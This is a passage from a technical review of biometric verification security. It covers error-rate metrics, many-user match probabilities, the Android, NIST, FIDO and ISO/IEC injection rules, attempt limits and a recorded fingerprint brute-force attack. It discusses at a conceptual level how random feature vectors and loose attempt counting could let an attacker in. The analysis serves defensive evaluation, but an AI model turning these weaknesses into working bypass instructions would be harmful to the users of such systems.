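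Averaging EERs across users can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose one user's genuine samples all score 0.9 and impostors to that account score 0.6, while another user's genuine samples score 0.5 and impostors score 0.2. With separate thresholds, both users have an EER of zero. A single threshold would accept all impostors to the first account, reject the second user, or, if set between 0.5 and 0.6, do both.

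*GANTouch* uses the EER only during training, so it doesn't choose a threshold from the test data. For the test it reports the half total error rate, (FPR + FRR)/2, and the two separate rates. The separate rates are necessary because an FPR of 0.12 with an FRR of 0.02 gives the same half total as the reverse, even though the system with the higher FPR is easier to break into.

A rate per attempt also leaves out retries, and the usual correction, which assumes the same chance of success on every attempt, can be wrong. If the attack of Habib and colleagues had a 37% chance on every attempt against every user, it would succeed against 90% of users within five attempts and 99% within ten. The measured figures were 67% and 77%. The attack tends to succeed against the easiest users first, so the users left for later attempts are harder to attack. The average rate therefore overstates the risk from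 repeated attempts in this case, and it also understates the risk from a single attempt for the easiest users.

Some systems check identity continuously, such as touch verifiers that examine every few swipes. *GANTouch* points out that an attacker has to pass many checks, so the chance of passing all of them shrinks exponentially. If the chance of passing each check is 10%, the chance of passing five independent checks is 1 in 100,000. But a feature-vector interface may let the attacker resend a vector that has already worked. Unless the system detects repeats or has updated its classifier, the same vector will pass every time, so the chance of passing all five checks is the same as the chance of passing the first, 10%.

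### One input against many users

The chance of impersonating *somebody* is much higher than the chance of impersonating a particular person. Suppose a system has N enrolled users and an input has the same chance, FMR, of matching each of them independently. It fails to match anyone with probability (1 − FMR)^N, so

Pr[at least one match] = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With a false match rate of 0.1%, the chance that an input matches at least one enrolled user is 1% for 10 users, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. An identification system compares each input with everyone enrolled, so the attacker only has to submit it once. In a verification system, the attacker has to submit the input once for each username, which adds at most one failed login per account. Trying five different inputs on each of 1,000 accounts would raise the chance of at least one match to 99.3%.

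Real users are not equally easy to match. Durbet and colleagues therefore give each user i a separate rate and replace the power by a product:

Pr[at least one match] = 1 − (1 − FMR₁)(1 − FMR₂)…(1 − FMR_N).

For a given average rate, differences between users can only increase this probability. The formula also applies to random vectors if each user's AR replaces the FMR. One user with an AR close to 1, such as the most vulnerable user of the voice random forest, is enough to make success almost certain.

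Dependence between matches has the opposite effect. If 1,000 users came in groups of ten so alike that any input matched all or none of a group, an attacker would have only 100 separate chances. At an FMR of 0.1%, the probability of a match would fall from 63% to 9.5%, but each success would open ten accounts. Durbet and colleagues therefore warn against inferring an identification system's error rate from its FMR alone.

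Durbet and Lafourcade turn the calculation around to find a *critical population*, the largest number of users for which an attacker needs at least S inputs to have an even chance of matching someone:

N = ln 2 / (S × (FMR + FMR²)).

This formula assumes independence and an identification system. A related calculation gives the number of people a system can enrol before there is an even chance that at least two of them match each other. This is a version of the birthday problem, and the number is much smaller because N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

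| FMR | Critical population for S = 4 | Users for a 50% chance that some pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 173 | 37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,733 | 118 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 173,000 | about 1,180 |

For the last row, Durbet and Lafourcade's text gives about a million and about 100 users, which do not follow from their formulas. Even with the corrected figures, a rate that is adequate for a phone with one owner can be inadequate for a large database. At an FMR of one in a million, an attacker needs about 69,000 inputs for an even chance of success against a ten-user system, but a single input has a 63% chance against a million users.

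### What the false positive rate is good for

Despite these omissions, the FPR has advantages over the other measures. Two laboratories with the same classifier, threshold and test samples should get the same FPR, and they can attach a confidence interval to it. A search gives only a lower limit on the WAP, and that limit depends on the searcher's skill. The attack introduced by Habib and colleagues raised the best known first-attempt success rate from 19% to 37% against the same classifiers, whose FPRs had not changed.

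The FPR is therefore useful for comparing verifiers if they are tested on the same data and the threshold is stated. *GANTouch* calls the zero-effort test an appropriate baseline for comparison with earlier work but warns that it can mislead when used alone. The FPR is also the rate to use in the many-user calculation when the attacker submits ordinary samples from people.

The FPR also estimates a real risk. Someone who finds a phone and holds it up to their own face is a zero-effort impostor, and the FPR is more relevant to that attempt than AR or the WAP. The estimate is fair only if the test impostors resemble the people likely to try unlocking the phone. A thief may be much like a random member of the test population, but a sibling who borrows the phone probably has a better chance than the average impostor.

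## Deployed systems, standards and access to the classifier

Random inputs threaten a real product only if the attacker can get data past the sensor, can try often enough, and faces a learned decision boundary rather than a distance threshold. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get data past the sensor, and they created a learned boundary by training a classifier for each user. They acknowledge that it is hard to find out exactly how real systems work.

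### Getting data past the sensor

Zhao and colleagues list several ways an attacker might use a program to submit inputs. A company may misconfigure an online service so that outsiders can reach its authentication interface. On a phone, app-testing tools can generate touches, and earlier research showed that a compromised touchscreen component can add touches of its own. Developers can also build a face system from separate online services, one that turns photographs into feature vectors and another that classifies the vectors. An attacker with access to the second service could submit any vector.

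Phone makers have to meet stricter rules under Android, which sorts fingerprint readers and face unlock into three classes. In Classes 2 and 3, matching has to run in an isolated environment that the operating system cannot read or alter. Feature vectors must not reach the main processor unencrypted, and even an attacker who controls the core of the operating system must not be able to inject data and pass as the user. A phone that meets these rules closes the raw-input and feature-vector interfaces to ordinary malware. Class 1 sensors may have an insecure pipeline, according to Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, but other apps cannot use them to verify the user.

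Remote identity checks are much more exposed. A customer opening a bank account, for example, photographs an identity document and then their own face, and a server compares the two. The camera belongs to the person being checked, who may be the attacker. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, states that the application cannot be certain that its data come from a trusted camera. Injection is easier on a computer, where software can imitate a webcam, than on a phone, where the attacker usually needs control of the operating system. On either device, the attacker replaces an image before feature extraction, so the relevant rate for noise is the raw acceptance rate (RAR).

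NIST covers injection in SP 800-63B, its guidelines for logging in to US government services, which it revised in July 2025. If a central server compares the samples, the system has to authenticate the sensor or the device containing it before capture, and send the data over a protected channel. NIST recommends comparing on the user's device, because a central server is open to attacks on a larger scale. It also recommends checking the sensor's integrity but does not always require it.

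The FIDO Alliance certifies remote face verification under requirements from January 2025. Vendors must document their protections against injected and replayed data, and a laboratory checks the documentation. The laboratory does not have to attempt an injection, although later versions may add such tests. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that an attacker cannot bypass the camera and inject data.

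### How many attempts the rules allow

NIST allows five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if the system also meets its requirements for detecting spoofs such as photographs and masks. After that, the system has to delay each attempt by at least 30 seconds, and it has to disable biometric login after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with spoof detection. The delays add only about 23 minutes to 50 attempts, so an attacker could easily make all 50.

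Android requires a PIN, pattern or password after at most 20 failed attempts. For Class 1 and 2 biometrics, the phone must ask for one of these, or for a Class 3 biometric, after three failures. The FIDO Alliance limits remote face verification to five transactions.

The table gives the chance of at least one acceptance under limits of this size. The first rate is the highest false match rate (FMR) that NIST permits. An AR of 0.10 is the average for the rebuilt face neural network, and the last column is for a verifier ten times as resistant.

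| Attempts allowed | FMR of 1 in 10,000 | AR of 0.10 | AR of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 41% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 65% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.20% | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 99.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 63% |

With five attempts, the attacker who submits random vectors is about 820 times as likely to succeed as the FMR implies. Keeping the risk over 100 attempts at 1% would require an AR of about 1 in 10,000, the same as the FMR.

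The rules for counting attempts can also favour the attacker. A FIDO transaction ends when the system accepts or rejects the person, and it may include several captures, up to a maximum that the vendor sets. If a system allowed three captures per transaction and compared each one, an attacker could submit 15 inputs in five transactions. At an acceptance rate of 0.10 per input, the chance of entry would rise from 41% with five inputs to 79% with 15. The FIDO Alliance measures its false accept rate (FAR) per transaction, so the FAR already includes these retries, whereas AR and RAR are rates per input.

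Android counts a failed trial only if the captured sample was of adequate quality. This helps users with wet fingers, but it makes the quality check less effective against noise. Suppose that one noise image in 10,000 passes the check and that the matcher accepts a tenth of those. Each submission then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. But rejected images do not count toward the limit, so the attacker can continue until 20 images have passed, which gives an 88% chance of success. This would take up to about 200,000 submissions, so a separate limit on all submissions would stop the attack. On a Class 2 or 3 phone, the attacker would first have to defeat the protections against injection.

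### Which products use a learned boundary

Manufacturers rarely publish their matching algorithms, so the evidence on the third condition is mostly indirect. Remote identity checks probably do not meet this condition, because the system has only one photograph of the customer, from the identity document, which is far too little to train a separate classifier for that person. The natural design is to compare two feature vectors using a common threshold. In that case, the bounds for distance-based matchers apply if the features are suitably centred.

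Phone fingerprint readers also seem to use similarity thresholds. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) describes the usual process as measuring how similar a new print is to the enrolled templates. But the similarity score can come from a trained network, so the acceptance region may not be a compact ball.

Learned boundaries are more likely in behavioural systems. Dimaratos and Pöhn compared three research systems that recognize people by how they type on a phone. One uses a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial kernel, and the other two measure distances from stored vectors. The SVM had the lowest equal error rate, at about 0.03, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the other two. The comparison is not fair, because the systems used different, small data sets and Dimaratos and Pöhn had to estimate the SVM's rate from its accuracy. Still, a developer looking only at error rates would have reason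 to choose the learned classifier.

NIST's definition of biometrics includes typing, gait and touchscreen pressure, so its rules cover behavioural classifiers. NIST forbids voice comparison for login and permits other biometrics only with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a phone holding a cryptographic key. An attacker who found an accepted random vector would still need that object. A private company that uses a behavioural classifier on its own server need not follow either rule.

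### What the official tests submit

None of these official documents requires a test with random or non-biometric inputs. The accuracy tests use samples from other people, and the spoof tests use copies of the target's face or finger.

NIST requires a false match rate (FMR) of at most 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group, measured on zero-effort impostors. Its previous limit was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST says it restricts the use of biometrics partly because the FMR does not "account for active impersonation attacks".

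The FIDO Alliance also tests with zero-effort impostors, and its requirements state that the resulting FAR gives no information about dedicated attacks. The requirements are inconsistent about which certification levels for authenticators, such as phones and security keys, must show a FAR of 1 in 10,000. The summary table applies this limit to the two levels with 245 test subjects, but the text applies it to a different pair, one of which has only 25.

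The table is probably right. Twenty-five subjects form 300 pairs, so even a test with no false acceptances would put the upper limit on the false acceptance rate at about 3/300, or 1%. With 245 subjects there are 29,890 pairs, and the same calculation gives almost exactly 1 in 10,000. At the levels with 25 subjects, vendors have to support the stricter figure with their own data.

Android requires a false acceptance rate (FAR) below 1 in 50,000. Its guidance defines this as the rate at which a model accepts "a randomly chosen incorrect input". The guidance refers to enrolling people for the measurement and describes no generated inputs, so "randomly chosen" does not appear to mean random data.

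Laboratories make printed photographs, screen images, masks or moulded fingers for spoof tests. Android's Class 3 allows a spoof acceptance rate of at most 7%, and FIDO's authenticator levels allow at most either 7% or 15% for each type of spoof. NIST recommends less than 7%. In Android's face tests, a spoof is valid only if it would pass as the target with spoof detection switched off. A tester could therefore include a noise image only after finding one that the matcher accepts.

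Android comes closest to acknowledging the problem in a note on the limits of its face test, which does not cover patterns that imitate no particular person but might match many people. According to the note, nobody has yet shown that such attacks work against face systems that measure depth, but it is plausible that someone will. Android promises to revise the test if that happens. Even a revised test would not cover random feature vectors, because the note concerns patterns presented to the camera.

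### Recorded attacks

In 2023, Chen and He tested ten phones from five manufacturers and showed that attempt limits and sensor protections can fail together. They obtained unlimited fingerprint attempts on every Android and HarmonyOS phone, and ten extra attempts on iPhones. They could also replace the image from the fingerprint reader on all the phones except the iPhones. The attack required physical possession of the phone and special hardware. They estimated that the fastest break-in would take 40 minutes.

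Chen and He submitted pictures of real fingerprints rather than noise, altered to resemble images from the phone's own sensor. They calculated the chance of success with the usual formula for repeated attempts, taking the chance per image to be the FAR times the number of enrolled fingers. At a FAR of 1 in 50,000, an attacker needs about 35,000 images for an even chance against one enrolled finger and about 8,700 against four. The FAR is the right rate here because the inputs come from people and the matcher looks for similarity. Against a verifier with an AR of 0.10, an attacker would need only seven random vectors for an even chance, so the same failures would do far more damage if the phone used a poorly trained classifier.

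These results describe phones of that date, and current models may no longer have the same weaknesses. Chen and He proposed changes to both software and hardware. Android's rule against injection mentions a compromised operating system, but Chen and He attacked the connection between the sensor and the processor. A separate rule requires phones to encrypt and authenticate identifiable biometric data, which should make it much harder to replace the data on that connection.

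No official body or academic group seems to have published a reliable count of injection attacks on remote face verification. The ISO/IEC draft cites French, German, Spanish and EU agencies that have identified such attacks as feasible. NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* says a system can be strong against spoofing and still accept synthetic video, but this doesn't show how often attackers exploit that weakness.

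None of these accounts includes an attack with uniform noise. The examples that the ISO/IEC draft lists from the research literature are all real, altered or synthetic biometrics, such as replayed videos, deepfakes, cloned voices and artificial fingerprints. The absence of noise attacks is only weak evidence that they would fail. Someone who impersonates a customer in a remote identity check usually has the customer's photograph, since the check requires an identity document, and a face swap made from that photograph is a much better guess than noise. A successful random vector might also look like an ordinary login in a service's records, unless the service stored the input.

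### Standards for detecting injected data

The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, sets out how to test whether a system detects injected biometric data. Companies already use it. iProov (2025), a face verification vendor, announced that an accredited laboratory had finished testing its product against the specification in September 2025 and that the product had passed at a high level.

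ISO/IEC 25456, the international standard in preparation, builds on the European specification. The working group circulated its first draft in April 2025 and took comments until June. No later version seems to be public as of December 2026, so its details may still change. Certification bodies have begun to act on NIST's revision. Biometric Update reported in *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria in July 2026 for the revised guidelines, which cover injection attack detection.

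The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes two kinds of defence. One detects the method of injection, such as a virtual camera or a modified phone. The other examines the data, either for traces of forgery or for the right response to an unpredictable request, such as turning the head left and then right. A noise image cannot show the requested movement, so a system with this kind of challenge should reject it without running the matcher.

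At the middle level, evaluators try at least ten types of forged or stolen sample and at least two injection methods over about 25 working days. At the highest level, they need 15 types, three methods and at least 30 days. They give each successful attack points for the time, skill, equipment and access it requires, and the product fails if an attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation succeeds. They also run at least 300 genuine transactions to check that the defences do not reject too many real users.

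A successful noise attack would score no points for access to the victim's biometrics, because it needs none. Its score would depend almost entirely on how difficult the injection was. If evaluators tried noise and it worked, the attack could therefore easily be serious enough to fail the product. But the draft defines an injected input as a biometric sample, and evaluators who follow the draft's list of examples would have no reason to try noise.

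The draft also covers only data that replace the sample before feature extraction, so it excludes attackers who submit a feature vector directly. A product could pass the whole evaluation with a classifier whose AR is 0.78, as long as nobody outside could reach the feature-vector interface.

### Should the classifier resist random inputs by itself?

One reading of this evidence is that random inputs are a minor risk in practice. Phones and remote face checks, the products with the most users, probably decide by similarity scores, and noise rarely scores high enough to be accepted. Noise also has to pass face detection, quality checks and often a challenge. An attacker who can defeat all of these could usually submit a convincing face instead. On this reading, a developer should spend money on protecting the sensor and detecting deepfakes before addressing AR.

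The other reading is that a classifier should remain safe when the checks in front of it fail. Chen and He showed that two layers of protection could fail on the same phone. A feature-vector interface bypasses face detection and quality checks, and an attacker who reaches one needs no photograph or deepfake software and needs to know only the victim's username. Attempt limits do not compensate for this, since five attempts give a 41% chance of success at an AR of 0.10.

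The first reading is more convincing for matchers that compare a face or fingerprint with a stored template, provided that someone has checked how the features are scaled. The second is more convincing for systems that train a classifier for each user, which are also the least likely to have been certified. A computer can test such a classifier in seconds. If it accepts none of 30,000 random vectors, its AR is below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which matches NIST's limit for the FMR. The FIDO Alliance's laboratories need 245 test subjects to establish the same figure for human impostors.
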